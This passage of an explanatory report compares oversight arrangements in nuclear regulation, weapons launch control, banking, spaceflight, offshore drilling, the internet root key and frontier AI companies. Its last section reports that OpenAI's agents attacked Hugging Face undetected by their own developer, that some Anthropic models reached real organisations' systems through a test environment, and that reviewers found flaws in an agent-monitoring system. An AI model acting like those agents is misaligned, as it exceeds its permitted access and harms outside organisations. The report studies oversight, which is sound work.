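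The smaller staff would also have less time for inspections. In March 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) described an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent. The inspectors permanently stationed at each plant would stay. An NRC employee told Nilsen that visiting inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. Without those visits, the agency would depend more on what the operators found and chose to report.

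### Reactors that begin at the Energy Department

A second order, also from May 2025, gave the Energy Department a larger role in approving reactors. It set up a pilot programme in which companies could build test reactors under the department's authority, without an NRC licence, and aimed to have at least three running by 4 July 2026. POWER Magazine's *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL* (2026) reports that the third reactor started a self-sustaining chain reaction on 30 June.

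To meet the deadline, the department rewrote its own safety and security rules and shared them with ten companies in the programme, but not with the public. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) found that the department had cut about two-thirds of the rules, or 750 pages. The new versions had fewer requirements for training guards and weaker protection for groundwater. The department said it had kept its safety and security standards while speeding up reviews. It isn't clear from the page count alone whether the department cut essential protections or repetition, and outsiders couldn't check before construction began because the rules were secret.

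Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reports opposing reactions from two specialists. Nick Touran, an engineer at a company outside the programme, was excited that the industry was finally building small reactors and could learn whether there was a market for them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought the programme was taking the country "back to the 1950s". Small test reactors can produce useful evidence at less risk than large power stations, so it may be reasonable to judge them by a lighter standard. The difficulty comes when a company wants to sell the design, which still requires an NRC licence.

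Later in 2026, the NRC adopted a rule that lets such a company rely on an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the military. The applicant must explain how the earlier approval satisfies NRC regulations and address any changes in the design, site or safety assumptions. Supporters included Valar Atomics, which built one of the three pilot reactors. Opponents feared that the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, the agency replies that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review".

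How independent the NRC's reviews are will depend on what its staff check themselves. Nieh told senators that if an Energy Department project had tested a fuel, the NRC would examine the data but not repeat the experiment. If the department missed a fault, the NRC could easily miss it too, and the department has a reason to want the tests to succeed. Tim Judson of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, called the scheme a "regulatory tunnel" in Common Dreams' *Coalition Rips Trump Plan to 'Rubber-Stamp' Nuclear Reactors as Dangerous and Illegal* (2026). Repeating every test would be wasteful, but the NRC could answer much of this objection by repeating a random sample, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

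The wider rewrite was still going on in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal from July that would change much of reactor licensing. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a rule published on 3 November set strict timetables for hearings in which members of the public contest a licence, but the NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers.

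Two weeks later the NRC narrowed the work of its advisory committee. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the agency's safety research. It would also lose its authority to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supported the change, which was due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC received significant objections. The committee's members may do better work on a few new designs than on dozens of routine renewals, but they will have fewer chances to notice a problem the staff have overlooked.

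### Why the safety record will not settle it soon

Supporters can already point to results. POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists the achievements that the NRC claimed after a year, including the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and a licence renewal in under 12 months. These show that the agency is working faster, but not whether its decisions are as good as before.

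Accidents are too rare for anyone to answer that question quickly from the accident record. Suppose that each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year and that the changes double it. With the 96 reactors now operating in the United States, the chance of at least one meltdown in ten years would rise from about 9 per cent to about 17 per cent. Ten years without a meltdown would still be the most likely outcome, so the public would learn very little from it about whether the risk had doubled. A single meltdown would not prove that the changes caused it, either.

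In September 2026, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, asked the agency what results would make it restore a dropped requirement. They supported efficient regulation but counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, and asked how the agency would track their combined effect (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Smaller problems, such as faulty valves and failed drills, are common enough to provide earlier warning. But if inspectors spend 40 per cent less time looking, they will probably find fewer of these problems even if the plants become less safe. The NRC would need to compare findings per hour of inspection, or keep some plants on the old schedule, to tell whether a drop in findings reflected safer plants or less inspection.

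### Keeping the bomb from the bomber

The first American separation of duties for nuclear weapons was physical. In 1946, Congress gave custody of the weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency. Early bombs had a separate nuclear core that the crew inserted before use. For a time, the Air Force held aircraft and the non-nuclear parts of bombs while the AEC kept the cores, so the Air Force could not carry out a nuclear attack without civilian cooperation.

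President Harry Truman refused the military's request for custody of nuclear weapons in 1948, but he transferred nine cores to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War, and more transfers followed. Later in the decade, designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, which made the weapon quicker to use and left nothing for civilians to store separately. By the early 1960s the military held most of the stockpile. The demand for readiness and the change in design had removed the safeguard of civilian custody, though hardly anyone had disputed its purpose.

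Coded locks restored part of the separation between holding a nuclear weapon and being able to use it. In 1960, members of Congress visiting Europe saw American bombs loaded on allied aircraft with very few Americans guarding them. Two years later, President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links installed on such weapons. These locks, built into the weapon, stop it from being armed without a code. The unit holding the weapon does not have the code until senior commanders send it, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. For decades the Navy's missile submarines had no comparable control, because a submarine that had lost contact with its commanders might then be unable to retaliate.

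### Two officers in a capsule

The two-person rule applies closer to the moment of launch. Former officers have described how crews would have launched Minuteman missiles, which stand in underground silos, in the 1970s:

1. A coded order reaches two officers in an underground control capsule. Each decodes it separately, and they compare their results.
2. They open a safe with two padlocks, each knowing the combination to only one. It contains the launch keys and sealed codes.
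3. They check the sealed codes against the order to confirm that it is genuine, then prepare the missiles for launch.
4. Each officer puts a key into a different switch. They must turn the keys almost simultaneously, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.
5. This counts as one vote. For an immediate launch, the crew of a second capsule must also vote.

An immediate launch therefore takes at least four officers. Bruce Blair, who served in these crews, wrote that a vote from only one capsule started a timer, and the missiles would launch when it ran out unless another capsule cancelled the order. This gave other crews time to stop two rogue officers, but still let the last surviving capsule retaliate.

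A safeguard can also be formally in place but do little in practice. Blair claimed that the Air Force had for years set the Minuteman unlocking code to eight zeros to avoid slowing a launch. The Air Force later denied ever using that code. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody realised for about 36 hours. Several people in turn should have checked whether the missiles carried warheads, but none did so properly. This looks much like the shirking Sagan described, since each crew could assume that an earlier one had checked.

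No unauthorised nuclear launch has ever taken place. The two-person rule may have helped, but its effect can't be measured from this record because nobody knows how many officers would have tried to launch without it.

### One person at the top

Four officers have to cooperate to launch a Minuteman missile immediately, but the US president may order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary or the military's senior officers. An aide stays near the president with a briefcase containing communications equipment and attack options, and the president carries a card with codes. The president can choose whether to consult anyone before giving the order. An officer at a command centre then uses the codes to verify the president's identity and sends the order to the crews. Land-based missiles could launch within minutes.

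Everyone below the president checks whether a launch order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a Minuteman officer in 1973, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. Senior officers have since said they would refuse an illegal order, but an order can be legal and still disastrous, and they would have only minutes to decide.

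The United States accepts this concentration because a missile from Russia could reach it in about half an hour, and one from a submarine even sooner. The president might have less than ten minutes to respond before American land-based missiles were destroyed. If three officials had to agree, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or isolating one of them. A sole decision-maker with a clear line of succession makes retaliation more certain, which should make an attack less attractive. Nuclear planners have long recognised this tension between preventing misuse and preserving the ability to act.

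The argument is much weaker when nobody has attacked, because a president considering a first nuclear strike could usually wait an hour for someone else's consent. Some members of Congress have proposed forbidding a first strike unless Congress has declared war. Opponents reply that allies rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if necessary, and that a first strike is hard to distinguish from a response when a warning system reports incoming missiles. Such warnings can be wrong. On 9 November 1979, a training exercise running on an American warning computer appeared to be a huge Soviet attack until officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing.

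Requiring a second person's consent only for the first use of nuclear weapons would remove much of the danger of one person's bad judgement while still allowing fast retaliation. It would not protect against a false alarm that persuaded everyone. Most decisions about AI, such as whether to release a new model, do not have a ten-minute deadline, so the nuclear case gives little support for leaving them to one person.

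### Inspectors who cannot punish

In international nuclear safeguards, different bodies handle measurement and enforcement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The inspectors count and weigh material, take samples and check seals and cameras. If they find a serious problem, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether the country has broken its obligations. The board can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

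This arrangement lets inspectors report a discrepancy without having to decide whether it justifies sanctions or war. It also keeps a powerful government from making its own intelligence the only official account. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway. Later searches found no revived programme, which supported the IAEA's separate assessment, but the inspectors had no power to stop a government prepared to act without the Council.

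Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors in Iraq checked mainly the material and sites that the government had declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere in the country. Governments responded in 1997 by agreeing on an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. It binds only the countries that accept it, so the agency still depends partly on the consent of those it inspects.

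The North Korean case showed the weakness at each stage. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council called on North Korea to comply and imposed no sanctions. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later. The inspectors had raised the alarm 14 years before the test, but the bodies with power to act disagreed about what to do.

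## Banking, spaceflight, offshore drilling and the internet's root key

Banks that trade on financial markets normally split the work between a front office, which makes the trades, and a back office, which confirms them with the exchange, pays what the bank owes and keeps the records. A trader can hide a loss from his manager for a while, but the exchange sends its own statements and demands cash whenever a position loses value. If someone other than the trader reads those statements, the bank soon discovers the loss.

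### The trader who settled his own trades

Barings, a London merchant bank, let Nick Leeson run both the trading desk and the back office of its Singapore futures business, where he became general manager and head trader in 1992. His authorised task was low-risk arbitrage, buying contracts on one exchange and selling matching ones on another at a slightly better price. He also made unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds and put the losses in secret accounts. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that control of the back office let him falsify the number and details of his trades.

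Leeson still had to pay the exchanges, so he asked the London office for the cash. The office sent it with no independent check on his requests, according to the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, who presented the official inquiry's findings to Parliament in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995). Managers in London generally believed they were lending the money to clients, but they did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

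The hidden loss had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. When Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995, the loss was £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought it to £927 million. The bank's recorded capital was about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought Barings might have survived if someone had discovered the loss at the end of 1994, so a working back office could still have saved the bank then.

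Barings had received several warnings. In March 1992 its managing director in Singapore wrote that the bank was "in danger of setting up a structure which subsequently proves disastrous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995). An internal audit in August 1994 found an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands. Clarke told Parliament that the auditors had recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but Barings had not done so.

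The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* reports, however, that the audit also accepted that Leeson must stay active in both offices, because the back office had too few experienced staff. The audit warned that profits would suffer if a competitor hired him. The auditor had identified the single point of failure, but removing it looked expensive because Leeson's arbitrage seemed to bring in over 60 per cent of the revenue from Barings' worldwide derivatives business.

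Outsiders noticed parts of the problem in January 1995. On 11 January, an official of the Singapore exchange wrote to a Barings manager after failing to get a proper explanation about the account. The Independent reports that the outside auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, then found 75 million dollars missing. Although the exchange was independent of Barings, it relied on the bank to answer its question. In February, two Barings officials flew from London and assured the exchange that the bank could meet its obligations.

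The Bank of England, which supervised Barings, also made a mistake. In 1993 it informally let Barings exceed the usual limit on large exposures without reporting them in advance, and it took almost two years to restore the limit. The inquiry could not determine whether this contributed to the collapse. Gordon Brown, then in opposition, asked whether a new commission should supervise banks instead. Clarke dismissed the idea as moving "a lot of brass plates about" while the same people did the regulating.

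As chancellor, Gordon Brown moved banking supervision from the Bank of England to a new body, the Financial Services Authority, in 1998. When the mortgage lender Northern Rock ran out of money in 2007, the Authority, the Bank and the Treasury were unsure who should take the lead. Parliament returned banking supervision to the Bank in 2013, largely because the institution that lends to failing banks needs to know them well. That need is one of the better practical arguments for giving two oversight functions to one institution.

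### Bank supervision and Credit Suisse

Bank supervisors get their money from the state or a compulsory levy, which makes them financially independent of the banks. They can also escalate. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want to copy the model for AI, describe the steps as a question, then a warning, then an order. Most disputes end before an order because the bank knows what comes next.

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) escalated through most of these steps with Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks. The figures come from FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023).

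| Step | What FINMA did at Credit Suisse |
|---|---|
| Inspect | 108 on-site reviews from 2018 to 2022, with 382 points for the bank to correct, 113 of them high-risk or critical |
| Warn | The worst supervisory rating from 2020, and a letter doubting that the management could run the bank in difficult times |
| Demand more capital | A target of 18.2 per cent of risk-weighted assets from the end of 2020, up from 14.3 per cent, and later 20 per cent |
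| Open formal proceedings | 11 completed against the bank and 3 against individuals since 2012 |
| Restrict business | Limits on specific activities |

FINMA also relied on an audit firm that Credit Suisse hired with FINMA's approval. The firm reported about 100 findings and recommendations a year, but until just before the bank's rescue it always confirmed that the bank met the conditions of its licence. FINMA sent in other specialists 23 times from 2015, sometimes to investigate serious weaknesses that the audit firm had not identified. The arrangement resembles the old one in Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, although nobody has shown that this firm falsified anything. The International Monetary Fund had recommended that FINMA consider hiring the auditors directly.

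Customers lost confidence in Credit Suisse after years of scandals and losses. They withdrew large sums in October 2022, and by mid-March 2023, after several American banks had failed, it was close to insolvency. On 19 March the Swiss authorities announced that its rival UBS would take it over with state support. That weekend FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, also had a restructuring order ready for signature that would have wiped out the shareholders and turned certain bonds into shares, raising the bank's capital by about 73 billion Swiss francs. The authorities preferred the merger because nobody had ever restructured a global bank this way, and if the restructuring failed, bankruptcy would have been the only option left.

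Rosenbacke and colleagues write that FINMA never used its strongest power. The Swiss parliament's Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) was more specific and regretted that FINMA had not withdrawn its recognition that the bank offered a guarantee of proper business conduct, which Swiss law requires for a licence. But the committee blamed the bank's directors and executives for the crisis and did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused it. FINMA (2024) responded by stressing that the committee had judged its enforcement lawful and mostly appropriate. It also noted the committee's view that formal proceedings have limited effect when a bank's leaders are unwilling to change.

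FINMA had good reason to hesitate, because taking away the licence of a bank with assets of more than 500 billion francs could have set off the crisis that supervision exists to prevent. The bank's directors presumably knew this, so the threat was hard to believe.

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, lacked sanctions of intermediate severity. It could not impose fines, and it could publish its proceedings only in exceptional cases. Over ten years Credit Suisse lost 2.1 billion francs in total and awarded more than 33 billion in variable pay. FINMA persuaded the bank to cut its planned variable pay for 2022 from 1.75 billion to 1 billion, but had not tried to compel such cuts because it expected to lose in court. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if its only serious sanction was to switch off a model that thousands of firms depended on. Smaller penalties that it could impose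 routinely might influence a developer more.

In 2017 FINMA also let Credit Suisse phase in the effects of a stricter way of valuing its subsidiaries. The committee found that without this relief, the bank would have fallen marginally short of its capital requirements in 2021 and well short in 2022. The relief was legal, but it kept the official figures from showing a shortfall that FINMA itself would have been responsible for acting on.

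### Columbia and the power to grant waivers

The manager of NASA's Space Shuttle programme was responsible for launching on time and within budget. He could also approve waivers, which let the shuttle fly even though some part did not meet a safety requirement. The safety engineers who might object got much of their funding from the programme. Each waiver helped the manager keep to his schedule, and nobody with comparable power was responsible for refusing waivers.

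The shuttle's design requirements prohibited foam insulation from breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft, but foam came off on most flights. As each crew returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as a repair job between missions. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the booster rockets. Managers asked for an analysis but kept flying, and the deadline slipped until after the shuttle Columbia launched. Meanwhile, NASA headquarters wanted a major part of the International Space Station finished by 19 February 2004, and distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date.

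The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam struck its left wing. Engineers tried three times to get images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's organisation had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. It recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The programme manager would still run the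 programme, but would need the authority's permission to waive a safety requirement.

NASA set up a version of this, which faced a hard test in June 2006. At the review before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, the agency's chief engineer and head of safety both declared "no-go" because foam might still break off one part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the two men accepted this and did not appeal. The flight returned safely, but that is weak evidence that he was right, since safe flights before the Columbia accident had misled managers.

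The new arrangement did change who had to make the decision and how openly. Two senior officials whose budgets the programme did not control put their objections on record, and Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them in his own name. But he was also under pressure to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010, so, as with an airline's inspectors, the final decision rested with someone who was not independent.

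NASA checks its most critical software in a similar way. A facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, which opened in 1993, examines code that other parts of the agency or its contractors wrote. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that this work has its own team, managers and budget. The Fairmont engineers can report a fault and press for a repair, but they can't stop a launch.

### The agency that leased, inspected and collected

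From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, sold companies the right to drill offshore, approved their wells, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the revenue. That share was more than ten billion dollars in some years, making it one of the federal government's largest sources of income apart from taxes. Faster drilling brought in more money, and strict inspections slowed it down. Even an honest director had reason to spend more time on revenue, because Congress would notice a billion-dollar shortfall sooner than a skipped inspection.

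By 2010 the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Some inspectors were close to the industry. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff at one Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it, and reported no violations.

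On 20 April 2010 a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. BP and its contractors had made the decisions that led directly to the blowout, but on 16 April the federal regulator had approved BP's procedure for closing the well, the same day BP submitted it. The regulator's rules did not require the pressure test that the crew later misread.

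The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split up the following month. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over revenue collection in October 2010. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety rules and inspections, so inspectors who could shut down a rig no longer worked for the office that collected revenue from it.

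All three bodies still answered to the interior secretary, and the leasing and safety bureaux reported to the same assistant secretary. In January 2011 the national commission on the disaster had proposed a safety agency whose director would have a fixed term and protection from political interference, but Congress did not create one. Dividing the agency also did not supply the expertise it had lacked. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau had long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

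The two bureaux were still separate in late 2025. But a secretary's order divided them, just as one had created the original agency, so a later secretary can merge them again without an act of Congress. Companies could reasonably welcome a merger, since an offshore project needs approvals from both bureaux, which use much of the same geological information. But a merger would also put the person who wants to sell leases back in charge of the people who inspect the wells, unless the new agency kept them under separate management.

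### The internet's root zone

The root zone is a short public file that tells computers where to find the servers for each top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. Whoever controlled it could in principle redirect or remove a whole country's web addresses. Until 2016, three bodies handled every change:

1. The operator of a domain sent a request to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California. ICANN checked that the request was genuine and that the new servers worked.
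2. The US Department of Commerce checked that ICANN had followed its procedures and authorised the change.
3. Verisign, an American company, edited the file and distributed it to the organisations that run the root servers.

No change could go ahead without the department's approval, though the department did not normally judge whether a change was wise. ICANN and Verisign did this work under agreements with the department, so the three bodies were less separate than the steps suggest.

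Other governments objected to one country having this role, and the United States gave it up when its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. Nobody replaced the department as the authorising body. Verisign now edits the file under a contract with ICANN, so one of the two remaining parties pays the other. No abuse of the root zone has become public since. One remaining protection is that the twelve separate organisations that run the root servers could refuse to publish a file that had obviously been tampered with.

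### Three keyholders and a locked safe

Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers verify that nobody has altered the root zone in transit. Verisign signs the zone with a working key, and ICANN signs Verisign's key with a more heavily protected one, the root signing key. ICANN keeps copies of the root signing key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California, and normally uses it four times a year in a scripted ceremony that anyone can watch online.

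Seven volunteers from outside ICANN are assigned to each site. Each has a metal key to a deposit box containing a smart card, and the device works only with the cards of at least three volunteers. Under this threshold rule, any five can block a signing. The volunteers cannot reach the boxes alone, because an ICANN employee has to open the safe that holds them. A second employee opens the safe that holds the device. A ceremony administrator carries out the script, and an internal witness records each step. Once the cards are inserted, the device signs the working keys that Verisign will use in the next quarter.

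These people confirm that they are signing Verisign's real keys. They do not examine the root zone, so a harmful change that ICANN and Verisign had both accepted would still get a valid signature.

In February 2020, a lock on one of the California safes failed during maintenance the day before a ceremony. ICANN postponed the event while locksmiths drilled the safe open, and held it four days late, on 16 February. The delay did not affect internet users, because the previous ceremony had produced enough signatures to last until the end of March. If ICANN had signed only a few days ahead, the broken lock could have made websites unreachable for everyone whose provider checks the signatures. The drilling also showed that whoever controls the building can eventually get into a safe. The design relies partly on cameras, sealed bags and witnesses to make a break-in by a dishonest ICANN hard to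 conceal.

Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. Several sent their metal keys to ICANN, whose staff opened the boxes while the owners watched by video. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three, so that nobody would have to repeat this soon. The response was sensible and the volunteers agreed to it, but for that ceremony one organisation physically held everything it needed to use the key, which the quorum was meant to prevent.

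Replacing the root signing key takes even longer, because computers all over the world must first be set to trust the new one. ICANN first replaced the key in October 2018, a year later than planned, after finding signs that some networks were not ready. It made the next key in 2023 but abandoned it when the supplier of the tamper-resistant devices stopped making them. All the devices had come from that supplier, and adding keyholders could not have removed that dependence. ICANN created another key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and scheduled it to take over on 11 October 2026.

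### What still connected the separate parts

In most of these cases, the parts that looked separate still shared a boss or a source of money.

| Case | What was separated | What still linked the parts | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Trading and settlement, in name only | Leeson ran both offices | London funded losses it could not see |
| Credit Suisse | The bank and its supervisor | The bank hired the audit firm, and closing the bank would have hurt the country | Years of warnings did not change the bank |
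| Columbia | Safety staff and programme managers | The programme funded much of the safety work and approved its own waivers | Managers accepted a known hazard |
| Offshore drilling before 2010 | Leasing, inspection and revenue, as offices within one agency | One director and a shared interest in revenue | Thin inspection and weak rules |
| Offshore drilling after 2010 | The same three functions, in separate bodies | One interior secretary, who can merge them | Weak investigations and enforcement persisted |
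| Root zone until 2016 | Processing, authorising and editing | Agreements with the US government | No known abuse, but other governments distrusted it |
| Root signing key | Keyholders, safe controllers and witnesses | ICANN's buildings, and one supplier of devices | A lock in February 2020, then travel during the pandemic |

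## AI companies and their outside evaluators

A frontier developer's safety testers and its sales staff do different jobs but answer to the same chief executive. In November 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still did much of their safety testing in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. All three also use outside testers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun letting some of them work inside the company.

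### Who decides inside the company

Each company's safety policy describes how a test result leads to a decision. The companies revise these policies often, and the table is based on the versions they published in 2025.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the model | Its own researchers, with some outside testers | Its own researchers, with some outside testers | Its own researchers, with some outside testers |
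| Advises | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff | Internal reviewers, and outside experts on some reports | Safety and responsibility teams |
| Decides | The chief executive, or someone he designates | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Can overrule | The board, advised by its Safety and Security Committee | The board | Google's senior management |

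OpenAI first used this version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. The advisory group reviewed the test results and concluded that neither model reached the framework's "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In August 2026 OpenAI judged that two newer models fell short of the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so it gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6. The company had written the threshold, judged the results and chosen the safeguards. Its staff probably know the models better than anyone else, just as Boeing's engineers knew the 737 MAX best.

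OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The committee's members are not the managers who want to launch, but they will mostly learn about a model from those managers, so they may be no better informed than the FAA was about the Boeing 737 MAX.

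Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is supposed to make sure the company follows its safety policy. Sam McCandlish, who held the post in November 2026, is also a co-founder. He can speak to the chief executive as an equal, which a hired safety manager might not dare to do, but a founder also has an unusually large interest in the company's success. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust offers some protection against this conflict of interest, because its trustees have no financial stake in the company and Anthropic designed the trust to elect a majority of the board.

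Wu and colleagues first ask whether the party a barrier restrains can change its rule. All three companies can. OpenAI's framework even lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms that the risk has changed and says publicly that it is relaxing them. The provision has a purpose, since a careful company that holds back alone may only lose customers to a careless one. But it also means that the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone else.

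In 2023 OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that had to approve either company's release of models above a certain capability. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold products built on its models, so it had little reason to refuse. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the board approved it.

### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face breach

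The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how quickly a company notices what its own systems are doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI's systems may have recorded signs earlier, but those signs could not help anyone stop the attack unless someone understood them.

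Three outsiders then investigated, two from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days at OpenAI and were then invited back twice, for six days in total. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To read everything in six eight-hour days, dividing the reading between them, the investigators would each have had to get through almost 500 items an hour.

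They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead, and acknowledged that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If the investigating agents shared blind spots with the agents they were investigating, as Ghanem's work suggests they might, the errors would be hard to find. More days on site would have helped, but with this much material, better tools for sampling and checking would have helped too.

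METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a separate review of its system for monitoring agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

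An outside evaluator can also cause the problem. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs that summer and found three in which its models had reached real organisations' systems through an outside company's test environment. Two of the organisations it managed to contact had not noticed. OpenAI had disclosed a similar case at Irregular, a company that runs such tests for several developers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one problem in a single test scenario.

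This is a common-cause failure among competing companies whose testing programmes were, on paper, separate. SC Media's commentary recommends recording the configuration used in every evaluation, so that a customer can check months later whether a newly discovered fault affected the results. The Hugging Face breach had a different cause and took place in OpenAI's own evaluation, so hiring another tester would not have prevented it.

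### What the companies promised and what they signed

Before 2026, outside evaluators worked largely by invitation. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots that lacked the formal access commitments METR thought evaluators needed. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that outside testers needed its approval to publish results of pre-release tests. OpenAI also kept the final say over its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

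On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators as the first of three steps to slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asked every frontier developer to admit several evaluators with different expertise, protect them from retaliation, let them speak directly to the board, and meet the conditions in the last column below.

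Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, the most generous that either company has announced, with Transluce's at OpenAI. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Forum's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more | That of highly privileged employees doing similar work, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data |
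| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff |
| Funding | Donations; METR takes no payment from developers but accepts free model use | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and office space | No payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with developers |
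| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may dispute cuts publicly | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if cuts affected its conclusions | Time-limited, and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy |
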